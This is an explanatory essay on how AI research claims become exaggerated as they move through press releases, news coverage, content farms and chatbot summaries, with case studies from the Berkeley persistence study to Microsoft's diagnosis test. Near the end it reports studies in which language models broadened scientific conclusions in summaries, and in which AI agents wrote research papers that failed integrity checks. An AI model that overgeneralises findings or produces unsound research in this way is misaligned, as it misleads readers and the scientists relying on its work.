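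In the newsletter article *Does Using AI For 10 Minutes Make You "Lazy And Dumb"?*, Health Nerd (2026) criticises the study more sharply. It attributes nearly all of the AI group's lower score in the third experiment to skipping, because a skipped question counts as unsolved. In the paper, however, the AI group's score was 13 points lower and its skip rate 7 points higher, so skipping can account for at most about half of the gap, and the rest came from wrong answers.

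Health Nerd also offers another explanation that is harder to dismiss. Some people in the control group may have had ChatGPT open in another window throughout. They would have kept using it for the last three questions, while people who had just lost the sidebar would not have bothered to open ChatGPT themselves. The researchers had asked participants not to use outside help, but people taking an online survey at home can ignore this.

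### The Berkeley case: how the claim travelled

The preprint appeared in April. By 11 May, Carnegie Mellon University, where the first author works, had published a story on its website by Cramer (2026), *Cognitive scientists found using AI for just 10 minutes impairs brain performance*. Wired also ran a story, and Health Nerd quotes its headline. In October the team presented a peer-reviewed version at a conference, and the University of California, Berkeley issued a press release. Cutts (2026), in *Are scientists to blame for sensationalist science news?*, gives the release's headline and notes that the release called the work a "landmark study".

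Later stories included Zhang (2026), a Chinese report headlined *用10分钟AI，人类专注力就打折* (roughly, "Ten minutes of AI, and human focus takes a discount"), and Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes for AI assistance to erode your motivation*, published on 26 October.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Claim about ten minutes of AI use | Distance from the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Liu and colleagues, abstract | Afterwards, people do worse without AI and "are more likely to give up" | One of the three experiments found no significant rise in skipping |
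| 11 May | Cramer, headline | It "impairs brain performance" | The researchers tested answers to questions, not brains |
| Before October | Wired, headline | It "might make you lazy and dumb" | A choice on three questions has become a character trait |
| 9 October | Berkeley press release, headline | It "erodes your ability to persist at hard things" | Nobody tested whether the effect lasts |
| 14 October | Zhang, headline | It reduces human focus | The researchers did not measure focus |
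| 26 October | Live Science, headline | It can "erode your motivation" | Motivation is an inference from skipped questions |

The ten-minute figure, the general "you" and the suggestion of lasting damage were all circulating months before Berkeley's release, so the release cannot have introduced them. It may explain when the October stories appeared and some of their wording. It may also have made the claim look more settled by attaching a university's name and the word "landmark" to it.

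Some of the later stories included much of the detail that their headlines lacked. Live Science accurately reported in its opening sentence that people did worse on similar tasks once the AI help was gone. Zhang described all three experiments and gave the number of people in each, but reported that the second had the same result as the first, with AI users answering wrongly or giving up. Zhang did not mention that the difference in giving up was not significant.

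Much of the strong language also came from the researchers. Liu and colleagues conclude in their paper that AI assistance "erodes precisely these capacities", meaning the capacities to regulate effort and to persist. On their project website, they describe a "heavy cognitive cost" after "just ∼10 minutes" of use. For the second experiment, they report the significant fall in correct answers in the website's text but show the non-significant skipping result only in a chart. Boutron and colleagues' definition of spin includes drawing attention away from a non-significant result, whatever the motive.

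The paper is much more careful in its list of limitations. It says that participants took the final questions immediately after losing the AI, and that nobody knows whether the effect lasts for hours or days. It also says that the chatbot was unusually helpful, and that one which guided people towards an answer might do less harm. Berkeley's headline could have reflected the first limitation by replacing "erodes your ability to persist" with "makes people more likely to skip the next few questions", which is less exciting but closer to what happened.

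### Who is responsible for a release

On 11 October the biologist Carl Bergstrom criticised the Berkeley release on Bluesky. He compared the study to one in which two groups dig holes, one with shovels and the other with trowels, and the researchers take the shovels away halfway through. Rachit Dubey, one of the paper's authors, replied that the press was "really misrepresenting our study" by implying that ten minutes of AI use will erode thinking. He said the authors had never advocated such language and were not at fault.

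Bergstrom answered that it is "ABSOLUTELY the author's fault" if a university press office misrepresents the work. Press offices let scientists check a story, though newspapers may not, and he thinks scientists have a duty to do so. Cutts, who reports the exchange, regards releases as advertisements. She agrees that researchers have considerable control over them, but thinks they have no such control over the news.

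The two men may have been arguing about different things. Dubey complained of "the press", which could mean Wired and the newspapers, while Bergstrom was talking about Berkeley's press office. Dubey works at UCLA, and the author with a Berkeley post is Brian Christian. The posts Cutts quotes don't show which of the five authors saw a draft.

On the general principle, the evidence supports Bergstrom. Sumner and colleagues report that scientists help write most university releases and that press offices seldom issue one without their approval. They conclude that the scientific authors bear most of the responsibility for exaggeration. In a preliminary survey, a surprising number of scientists admitted that their own releases had been exaggerated. In this case, the team's website also makes it unlikely that the press invented the emphasis on ten minutes. Dubey's objection to words like "dumb"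 is stronger, because the team did not use them.

But he too had spoken to reporters in sweeping terms. Engadget's *There's yet another study about how bad AI is for our brains* quotes his warning about a "generation of learners" who will not know what they are capable of. The experiments lasted about 15 minutes, so the warning was a prediction rather than a result. Engadget did report that the study had not yet passed peer review.

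### Company announcements

When a university announces a result, the researcher and the press officer are different people, and the university usually doesn't sell what the researcher tested. A journal or conference may also have reviewed the paper. When an AI company announces that its model has done something new, one organisation has built the model, run the test, written the announcement and put the product on sale. The company may not publish a paper that day, or ever.

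The health studies measure exaggeration by comparing a press release with the paper it describes. Sumner and colleagues could call a release exaggerated because they had that paper. If a company publishes only a post, nobody can make this comparison. Readers can only ask whether the post is true, and they may need access to the model, its output or the test to find out.

An episode from October 2025 shows how such a claim can grow inside a company within days. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems, many of them still unsolved, and Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists them and their status. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025), the episode began on 12 October, when the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck posted that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search" and had "solved" problem 339 by finding that somebody had solved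 it 20 years earlier. The quotation marks around "solved" were his, and the post made clear that the solution already existed.

The mathematician Mark Sellke reported that GPT-5 had dealt with ten more problems that were "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven others. The phrase was accurate, since the website did list them as open. Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, changed this to a claim that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems and that all of them had been open for decades.

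Changing two words had changed the meaning. On Bloom's website, "open" means only that Bloom does not know of a paper with a solution. GPT-5 had found such papers. Bloom replied that the post was "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). Demis Hassabis, who runs rival Google DeepMind, called it "embarrassing". Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised.

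The Decoder adds that Bubeck, who knew what the model had contributed, later used the ambiguous phrase "found solutions" himself. The phrase can mean working solutions out or looking them up, and readers who saw it in a post from an AI company had every reason to assume the former. The Decoder's report also slightly misquotes Bloom, replacing "misrepresentation" with the milder "misinterpretation".

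The Erdős correction came quickly because the facts were public. The problems were on a website, the solutions were in published papers, and Bloom knew both well enough to object. When a company reports a score on a private test, or a result from an unreleased model, outsiders can't check the claim as Bloom did. The speed of the Erdős correction is a poor guide to how long other mistaken announcements go uncorrected.

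GPT-5's original achievement was real. It had found papers that a specialist in these problems had missed, and Bloom called its literature search useful and impressive. If Weil had repeated what Bubeck first wrote, he would have accurately described a useful tool. Nusca does roughly that, calling the model a better search engine and not a second Gauss. The episode doesn't show that company announcements are generally false. AI has also solved major open problems since then, so the episode isn't evidence about what AI can do in mathematics today.

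### From health research to machine learning

The measured link between press releases and news comes from health research in Britain and the Netherlands, but part of it should carry over to AI. Science reporters with little time are likely to reuse a release's wording whether the subject is a drug or a chatbot. An editor who picks a health story for its topic will probably pick an AI story for the same reason, so keeping the phrase "without reference tools" in the Model M release would be unlikely to reduce its coverage. Neither the British studies nor the trial tested this for machine learning.

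The percentages should not carry over to machine learning, because two of the three kinds of exaggeration they describe are rare in work that tests models on benchmarks. Such work seldom gives health advice or draws causal claims from correlations. The third kind, turning a result in mice into a promise for patients, is much like turning a model's score on written cases into a claim about its performance in clinics.

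The coders would also have missed the main faults in the Berkeley headline, which drops the setting and implies a lasting effect. The headline concerns a randomised experiment on people, so the scales for correlations and for animal research would not apply. Unless the release also contained advice, the coders would have found nothing to count. To measure such faults, researchers would have to check whether a release keeps the model version, the settings, the task, the comparison group and the length of the study.

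They would also have to decide which version of the paper to use, because a story could exaggerate one version and accurately report another. The health studies relied on published, peer-reviewed articles, which, unlike preprints, rarely change. In a version of the Liu paper that Health Nerd quotes, the authors warn of profound long-term effects "if brief exposure produces measurable erosion", a condition that their results appear to meet. In another version, the warning applies only if the findings hold over longer periods, which nobody has tested.

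The timing also differs. In the health studies, a release normally came out with the paper, and the news followed. The persistence study had been in the news for months before Berkeley's release, and the Erdős claim spread without a release or a paper. For results like these, a more careful press office would be involved too late or not at all, so the wording that matters is in the preprint's abstract, the project website and the first posts by the people who did the work.

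## What newsrooms add and leave out

Newsrooms can repeat a university's or company's inflated announcement, correct it, or add new errors. Much of the exaggeration in health news starts in the press release, but reporters and editors still decide which results to cover, whom to quote and what to cut.

### How a research story is made

Suppose a reporter at a general news site receives the Model M press release at ten in the morning and has to file by four. The reporter reads the release and the preprint's abstract, interviews one of the researchers and emails two outside experts, one of whom replies. An editor then cuts the story from 700 words to 450, and might remove the phrase "without reference tools" even if the reporter found it and put it in the ninth paragraph. Someone else writes the headline, often without opening the preprint.

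Few newsrooms employ a specialist who would notice that a phrase from a paper had been left out. The shortage is most obvious when coverage of a subject suddenly grows. In early 2020, "basically every journalist had to be a science journalist", according to Times Higher Education's *Journalists 'gloss over' preprints' unreliability*. AI coverage surged in much the same way after ChatGPT appeared, and many of the people now writing it probably came from other beats.

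Reporters also depend on the people who announce a result. Liang and Kurenkov, in *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand*, describe OpenAI's habit of showing its work to journalists before most other researchers see it, so that stories can run on the day of the announcement. Early access gives reporters time to read the paper, but the independent experts they would normally consult may not have seen it yet. Waiting a week for those experts' opinions means publishing after everyone else.

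### Evidence of uncritical coverage

*An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study by Brennen and Nielsen for Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, examined eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles centred on industry products, announcements and initiatives. Industry also supplied 33% of the distinct sources, almost twice the share from universities, as Nielsen later noted in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. *UK journalists too influenced by the tech industry* reports that outlets presented AI as a good answer to problems as minor as slow coffee delivery, but rarely asked whether it was the best answer or how well it would work.

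The 60% figure describes what the articles were about, so a story that harshly criticized a product launch would count towards it. The claim that the coverage was uncritical rests on the researchers' reading of the articles, which is harder to check than a count.

For *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan analysed over 50 articles from the New York Times, CNN, the Financial Times, TechCrunch and VentureBeat. They sorted the recurring faults into four groups: misleading comparisons between AI and people, exaggerated or false claims, uncritical use of sources with something to sell, and missing or buried limitations.

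"Eighteen Pitfalls to Beware of in AI Journalism" lists 19 problems in a 1,500-word New York Times feature from December 2019 about Bakpax, an educational product. Nearly all the sources were company spokespeople, and the article played down the work of the teachers who wrote and digitised the assignments. A CNN story from the same year had the headline "AI may be as effective as medical specialists at diagnosing disease". The study it covered had found that fewer than 1% of papers on such tools followed robust reporting practices. CNN quoted an expert who called this the real message, but only at the end of the story.

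Kapoor and Narayanan had the impression that many articles mislead in similar ways, so they looked for patterns. Their list helps readers spot faults but can't show how common those faults are in AI news as a whole. A few items are also matters of opinion. For instance, they object to calling AI systems "black boxes" because the phrase lets developers avoid responsibility, but many researchers use it to mean that they can't yet explain a model's output.

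### Evidence of caution

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Disappointment or hype?*, which analyzed 208 articles from three American newspapers. The articles appeared between July 2021 and June 2022, and all had AI as a central topic. Three trained graduate students coded them on 40 variables, including whether costs or benefits dominated, whom the reporter cited, and whether the language was grandiose or disappointed. Agreement between the coders was high.

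| Articles | Number | Costs dominate | Benefits dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 208 | 37% | 46% |
| Washington Post | 48 | 50% | 29% |
| New York Times | 60 | 43% | 38% |
| Wall Street Journal | 100 | 27% | 58% |
| Cite only people invested in the product | 52 | 21% | 71% |
| Cite invested people and others | 115 | 32% | 46% |
| Cite nobody invested in the product | 41 | 71% | 12% |

Most articles contained neither hype nor disappointment, as the coders defined them. The hype usually took up a sentence or two and came from someone in the industry. Disappointment was more common, and some articles built their headlines around it. Just over half of all articles mentioned AI's shortcomings. "Cautious" in this study therefore means without grand promises, since benefits still dominated more articles than costs did.

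Two researchers at the universities of Manchester and Groningen studied recurring ways of talking about AI in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023, a period that includes ChatGPT's first ten months. They found fascination mixed with a good deal of tension and doubt, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. All three papers treated AI's arrival as inevitable but its consequences as uncertain. João Magalhães, one of the researchers, still faults journalists. He thinks that presenting AI as inevitable served the big technology companies, and that reporters should have given more space to people who wanted to resist it.

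These findings are easier to reconcile than they look because the studies cover different countries and years, and the American and international ones chose elite newspapers with the staff to be sceptical. Outlets also differ within a single year, as the gap between the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal shows. The American sample also includes the uncritical coverage that the Reuters Institute described. A quarter of the articles cited only people invested in the product, including university researchers who had built the system, and those articles were overwhelmingly positive.

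Choosing different sources might change the tone less than the table suggests. A reporter covering a product launch calls the company, and one investigating a harm calls the people affected, so the kind of story may determine both the sources and the tone. Still, among articles that cited only invested people, 38% of those in the New York Times emphasised costs, compared with 7% of those in the Wall Street Journal. Close reading showed that the journalists had added their own criticism.

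Positive coverage seems to be the norm across the wider literature. Nielsen cites a review of 30 studies that found "largely positive evaluations", and Canadian research that found few critical voices. But tone is a poor measure of accuracy, because enthusiastic and gloomy stories can both be right or wrong about details such as who took part in a test. None of these content analyses systematically checked stories against the papers behind them, which is the only way to find out whether a story changed a comparison the paper made.

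### The robot hand and the Rubik's cube

In October 2019, OpenAI announced that it had trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) explain in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* that an existing program, the Kociemba solver, chose which faces to turn. The neural networks, trained entirely in simulation, had to sense the cube and turn it without dropping it. The natural comparison was with earlier robot hands. Fifteen months before, the same kind of hand could only manipulate a solid block.

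Some coverage invited readers to compare the machine to a person working out the puzzle. The Washington Post reported that the researchers said they didn't "explicitly program" the machine to solve it. The newspaper later added a correction saying that the research had focused on handling the cube, "not on solving the puzzle". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI hype, quotes both passages in JPT's *An Epidemic of AI Misinformation*. Futurism, a technology news site, also added a clarification to its story.

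The hand's physical performance also depended on how the cube's faces were tracked. The best results used a cube with built-in sensors that reported the position of each face over Bluetooth. In ten trials, the researchers gave the hand a solved cube and had it carry out a scramble, which is as hard as solving one. It completed all 26 quarter-turns in two trials and at least half of them in six. When cameras had to read the faces instead, the hand never finished the sequence and got halfway twice.

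The often-quoted 20% success rate comes from two successes in ten trials, so the true rate could be from about 3% to 56%. The rate may also be higher for a typical scramble, because almost every scramble can be undone in fewer than 26 quarter-turns.

Reporters could have found most of this on the day in OpenAI's own post, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), which gave the 20% figure and named the solver. The post was less clear about the sensors. It listed the special cube among the prototypes but didn't say that the success rates came from it. The title also added to the confusion. Marcus blames the company's post and video as well as the press.

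Anyone who read only the headline of MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube* would have thought the result mattered mainly because a robot had solved the puzzle. The article itself says that this is not the main reason.

Marcus also gives an example of an error that began in a newsroom. The Economist published an interview with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and described its answers as "unedited". A journalist had picked each answer from five candidates, based on coherence and humour.

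### Microsoft's comparison with doctors

In June 2025 Microsoft announced a result that resembles the invented Model M study. Its system, MAI-DxO, makes a language model play a panel of five doctors who discuss a case. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Each case began with a few sentences about the patient, and the system or doctor then had to ask questions and order tests before naming a diagnosis. The most accurate version of MAI-DxO got 85.5% right, while 21 doctors averaged 20%.

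The researchers told the doctors not to use search engines, language models or any other online source, because the cases are online and a search might have turned up the answer. They also wanted to measure the doctors' own ability. "Four times as accurate as doctors" therefore compares the system with doctors working in a way they normally would not. All 21 doctors were generalists, who in practice might have sent many of these patients to a specialist. No patient in the set was healthy, so the test couldn't measure how often the system would diagnose a disease that wasn't there.

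The doctors saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the 85.5% covers all 304. This difference doesn't explain the gap, because the AI systems tended to do slightly better on those 56. Nobody knows how large the gap would be if the doctors had their usual tools but could not look up the answers.

King and Nori (2025) state in the first paragraph of Microsoft's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, that the system's success rate was "more than four times higher" than that of experienced physicians. They mention much further down that the doctors had no colleagues, textbooks or AI to consult. The only reason they give for this restriction is a fair comparison with "raw human performance", and they leave out the concern that doctors might find the answers online.

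News outlets with the same announcement in front of them made different choices:

- Medical Economics, a trade magazine, put the condition in its first sentence, joking that Microsoft's AI could now outsmart doctors, or at any rate doctors "with limited resources".
- EMARKETER's *Microsoft AI tops human physicians in diagnostic accuracy* also told readers about the missing aids. But it reported 85% accuracy alongside a 20% cut in costs, and those figures belong to different versions of the system. The version that saved 20% was right 80% of the time. The most accurate version ordered tests worth $7,184 per case, more than twice the doctors' $2,963.
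- Fortune (2025) reported that the system was "trained using the standard Medical Licensing Examination". Microsoft's post mentions that exam as an older kind of test that it wanted to move beyond, and the paper says that MAI-DxO involves no change to the underlying model.

Medical Economics reported the comparison fairly in a few words, so lack of space is a weak excuse for leaving it out. Doctors noticed the problem too. In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) object that the media based bold claims about replacing clinicians on an artificial test that had not yet been peer-reviewed.

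### The 2026 dispute over AI and doctors

In August 2026, the medical journal JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla. They write that generative AI already "rivals or outperforms" doctors at five mental tasks, including diagnosis and choosing tests. They expect AI alone to do better than doctors who use AI, because doctors will overrule the AI's correct advice.

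The article bases its argument on a review of research published since January 2024 and reports no new trial, so what the doctors could use depends on the study. Its conclusion is also more tentative than its opening. The clinical reference service epocrates quotes the authors as saying that better care from AI alone is "unsettling but seems probable".

Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) called the article an "opinion piece". Landymore (2026), in *American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper*, called it a "study", under a headline about a "Paper Finding AI Is Now Outperforming Doctors". The headline's present tense is defensible, because the article includes claims about what AI can already do. However, the headline dropped "rivals" from "rivals or outperforms" and presented an argument as a finding.

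John Whyte, the association's chief executive, disputed the article, telling Landymore that some of the studies it relied on were simulations and that others contradicted it. He pointed to research from February in which most patients struggled to get useful advice from chatbots. This is probably the randomised trial in Nature Medicine that UCSF's *Editor's Pick* lists, which tested AI as an assistant for the general public. If so, it is a good reason to doubt that patients would do well with a chatbot and no doctor, but it is weaker evidence on whether AI can diagnose a case from complete information. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since Vinod Khosla invests in technology and the association represents doctors.

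In another trial, clinicians with conventional resources scored 75% on average, those who also had AI scored 82% or 85% depending on when they consulted it, and AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of the doctors with AI. The Brighter Side covered the trial under the headline *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*. The headline is fairer than it would have been for Microsoft's test, because the comparison group had its usual references. But "doctors" here means only those without AI, and the headline leaves out that AI helped the others nearly match the score of AI alone. The result also doesn't clearly support the claim that doctors make AI's performance worse.

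Some favourable comparisons come from more realistic tests. Slashdot's *In Real-World Test, an AI Model Did Better Than ER Doctors* (2026) reports on a study in Science, and its headline limits the claim to one model and one kind of doctor. The researchers stressed that the AI worked from text alone, while doctors also have to interpret images, sounds and a patient's manner.

### Telling readers that a study is a preprint

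Microsoft's paper was a preprint when it made the news, as many machine learning papers are. The best figures on how often reporters mention that a paper is a preprint come from Covid research. Alice Fleerackers and colleagues analysed 457 stories in 15 online outlets about 100 widely covered preprints from January to April 2020. They searched for the word "preprint" and for phrases that described the work as unreviewed, preliminary or in need of verification.

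A little over half of the stories contained at least one such signal, according to The Journalist's Resource's *News media outlets vary widely in how they cover preprint studies*. Wired and Medscape included one consistently. The New York Times and The Conversation, whose writers are academics, each did so in less than half of their stories. More than 90% of all the stories linked to the study, so readers could usually find out by clicking.

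Zeng (2023), in *Changes in health communication in the age of COVID-19*, found much the same in 468 stories about preprints from the first half of 2020 that had not appeared in a journal. Of these stories, 49% gave no sign of the paper's status. Only 15% mentioned peer review, the detail that matters to readers. The word "preprint" appeared in 41%, but the science blog Absolutely Maybe notes that few readers can define it accurately. Medical and biology publications did best, with no sign of the paper's status in 24% of their stories, compared with 57% in general news outlets. These figures may overstate how often the press disclosed a paper's status, because Zeng searched for keywords such as "early", which can appear for other reasons.

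Both studies cover the first months of the pandemic, when reporters from every beat were learning what a preprint was. John Inglis, who co-founded the two servers involved, saw an improvement within a year. Journalists then became warier of preprints. Alperin, Shores and colleagues (2024), in *Stark Decline in Journalists' Use of Preprints Postpandemic*, tracked 92 outlets and estimated that by December 2023 they mentioned 68% fewer preprints than the pre-pandemic trend predicted.

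arXiv was the exception, with no estimated fall. The estimate is imprecise enough to allow for a drop of almost half, and arXiv carries physics and mathematics as well as machine learning. But it suggests that the caution reporters learned from Covid may not have spread to AI. None of these studies counted how many AI stories disclose that a paper is a preprint.

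## Reposts, content farms and machine summaries

Other sites can copy a news story within minutes of its publication. The person or language model rewriting it often works from the story without reading the paper, so the rewrite may drop more of the paper's conditions and is unlikely to restore those the story left out.

### How sites copy a story

Suppose a news site reports that an AI system "diagnosed patients more accurately than doctors". The site maintains a feed, a machine-readable list of its newest articles. An aggregator's software checks the feed every few minutes and downloads the story. A person or a language model then rewrites it, since a word-for-word copy is easy to spot and more likely to lead to a copyright complaint.

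Some sites show different headlines for the copy to different readers and keep the one that gets the most clicks. The test doesn't measure accuracy, so "500 written cases" stays in the headline only if readers click on it. Search engines then list the copy, and recommendation feeds such as Google Discover show it to people who never searched for the subject. Other aggregators may also repost it.

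*Neuf agents d'IA testés en recherche autonome sur des questions ouvertes* (2026), published by the French site Le Fil IA, is a one-minute summary of a story in The Decoder. The site discloses above the text that AI agents wrote the summary, that a second model checked the sources online, and that nobody read it before publication. Le Fil IA monitors 46 feeds, updates eight times a day and links to the story it summarised.

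### What the copies earn

Content farms mostly sell advertising space through automated auctions, so companies may not know which sites carry their advertisements. According to NewsGuard (2026), which rates the reliability of news sites, a farm called News 24 falsely reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to cancel its Super Bowl sponsorship. Coca-Cola was not a sponsor. The page carried advertisements for Expedia, AT&T and several other large brands. In an earlier two-month check, NewsGuard found 141 major brands advertising on such sites.

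Some operators make money from links instead. Waugh (2025) explains in *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms* that many of them are specialists in search rankings. Search engines treat a link to a site as a sign that it is worth reading, so a network of fake news sites can push a customer's page up the results even if hardly anyone reads the articles.

The original publishers pay for the reporting but may lose visitors to the copies. According to FIPP, a trade association for media companies, Google searches sent 38% fewer visitors to more than 2,500 publishers' websites in the year to April 2026. The smallest publishers lost 60% of their search visitors over two years. Copying can't explain the whole decline, because search engines now answer many questions on the results page, where readers can get an answer without visiting either the original or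 the copy.

### How many AI-written news sites there are

By March 2026 NewsGuard had identified 3,006 AI content farms, more than twice as many as a year earlier, and was finding 300 to 500 new ones a month. If that rate has held, the total is now between 5,700 and 7,500. NewsGuard's first count, in 2023, was 49, according to iTnews' *AI powering clickbait news sites*.

NewsGuard counts a site only if AI produces a substantial part of its content, the site does not clearly disclose this, and an average reader would assume that people wrote it. Le Fil IA would not qualify because of its notice. Detection software finds candidates, and NewsGuard's analysts confirm them.

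The French journalist Jean-Marc Manach has found far more. According to *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026), his list had passed 15,000 sites in French alone by July 2026, compared with about 4,000, mostly French, a year before. Fewer than 300 operators run most of them. The two totals are not directly comparable, because Manach has spent more than two years searching mainly in one language. His total still suggests that NewsGuard's is well below the true number, even though NewsGuard sells its list to advertisers and so has a commercial reason to stress the problem.

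Neither count measures how many of these sites cover AI research or how many people read them. Search and recommendation systems also differ in how they treat these sites. Huo (2026) reported in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that ChatGPT's answers drew on a group of sites posing as local newspapers, while Google's products avoided promoting them.

### AI-written text in newspapers

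Real newspapers publish machine-written text too. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. They ran each one through Pangram, a commercial program that labels a text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed.

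Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, a combined 9.1%. The share was 9.3% at newspapers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. It was 16.1% for science and technology articles, and at one newspaper chain Pangram flagged about two thirds of the articles in that category. But the category includes far more than research news, and the topics were assigned by a language model whose labels matched those of human checkers about 77% of the time.

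The makers of Pangram are among the study's authors, so the detector's accuracy needs separate evidence. Pangram flagged five of 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, when ChatGPT had barely appeared and almost none could have been machine-written. At that rate, about 190 of the 17,059 newspaper articles it flagged, out of 186,507, would be false alarms. In a test on 1,000 articles, a rival detector, GPTZero, matched 98% of Pangram's "human" labels but only 78% of its "AI" labels. The researchers think the two programs treat mixed text differently. The overall figure of 9% is therefore fairly solid, although the label on any single article may be wrong. NewsGuard also uses Pangram, so a flaw in the detector would affect both sets of figures.

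The researchers checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI. Of the newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI use, and two had a policy that banned it.

To check accuracy separately, the researchers read 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written. They looked for hallucinated claims, meaning fluent statements that are false or unfaithful to their source, such as invented quotations, wrong statistics and misdated events. They found at least one in 41% of the AI-generated articles and 5% of the human-written ones. The 95% confidence intervals are about 32% to 51% and 2% to 11%, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

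The 41% excludes mixed articles, in which a reporter may have used AI only to polish a few paragraphs. The software may not be the only cause of the errors, because AI-generated articles are more common at small newspapers, which have fewer editors to catch mistakes. Human-written articles are still the great majority, so a reader would have met more errors in them if both samples were typical. About 2% of all the articles would be AI-generated and contain a hallucinated claim, while between 4% and 5% would be human-written and contain one.

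This check also doesn't detect missing conditions, which are a different fault from invented quotations. A story about Model M that got its numbers and quotations right but left out the ban on reference tools would have passed.

### How chatbots broaden research findings

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, came closer to testing the missing condition. They had ten language models summarise 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and some of the models also summarised 100 full medical articles. They repeated this with different instructions and settings, producing 4,900 summaries.

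The researchers coded a conclusion as broad if it had at least one of three features:

- It was generic, describing a whole category without a number or a word such as "many". "Parental warmth is protective" is their example.
- It used the present tense for a result, where the past tense would have tied the finding to the people studied.
- It recommended an action instead of describing a result.

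They then compared each summary with its source. One paper reported that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary left out the dose, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

A broad conclusion appeared in 20 of the 100 medical abstracts and in 65 of ChatGPT-4o's 100 summaries of them, an excess of 45 percentage points. The table shows this excess, which is the main result, for a simple request to summarise and for one that added "do not introduce any inaccuracies".

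| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 36 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | 31 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
| Claude 2 | −1 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |

The range of 26% to 73% in the paper's abstract comes from ChatGPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek. Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more common in every model that received both requests, except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across the models, it nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have prompted them, just as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this. Telling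 the models to work "step by step" made no significant difference.

For the full articles, the researchers also compared the models' summaries with the short summaries of medical papers that experts write for doctors in NEJM Journal Watch. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the papers, but those by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were. The odds ratio for the models' summaries against the experts' was 4.85 (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

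The paper's abstract misreads this ratio as "nearly five times more likely", but odds ratios exaggerate differences between common events. The paper makes the same mistake when it describes Llama 3.3 as 39 times more likely than the original abstracts to generalise. The 100 medical abstracts contained 20 broad conclusions, so no model could have produced more than five times as many. A journalist who accurately repeated either figure would still mislead readers.

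The experts also set a high standard for comparison. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that university press officers, who have reasons to promote a result, might generalise more. The coding is strict too, because it counts changes of tense that can be harmless. DeepSeek wrote that weight-loss surgery "is associated with" fewer cancers in adults with obesity, where the paper had "was associated with", and few readers would understand the two differently.

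The tense matters more for machine learning, although the study did not test papers from that field in particular. Human bodies change slowly, so a drug that worked last year will probably work this year. But changing "Model M diagnosed 86% of the cases" to "AI diagnoses 86% of cases" turns a result for one version in March into a claim about whatever system the reader is using today. The generic form is misleading in the same way, because it turns a result about one model into a claim about a whole class of models.

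All ten models are now old. Peters and Chin-Yee concluded that newer models tended to generalise more, and each later version of Llama and Claude did. But ChatGPT-4.5, the newest model they tested, generalised less than GPT-4 Turbo. This trend is too uneven to project onto the chatbots of late 2026, and the study's percentages should not be quoted as if they described those chatbots. The Annenberg School's October 2026 news item on chatbots and causal language suggests, however, that the general problem persists.

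### The 114 "AI research papers"

On 3 December 2026, the business news site EconoTimes published *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers*. Most readers would take "AI research papers" to mean papers about AI, written by people, and "integrity problems" to mean misconduct, so the headline seems to accuse many AI researchers of fraud.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI agents on research tasks. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and the conditions a good one would have to meet. Each agent attempted every follow-up, running the experiments in code and writing a paper. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity part of the test.

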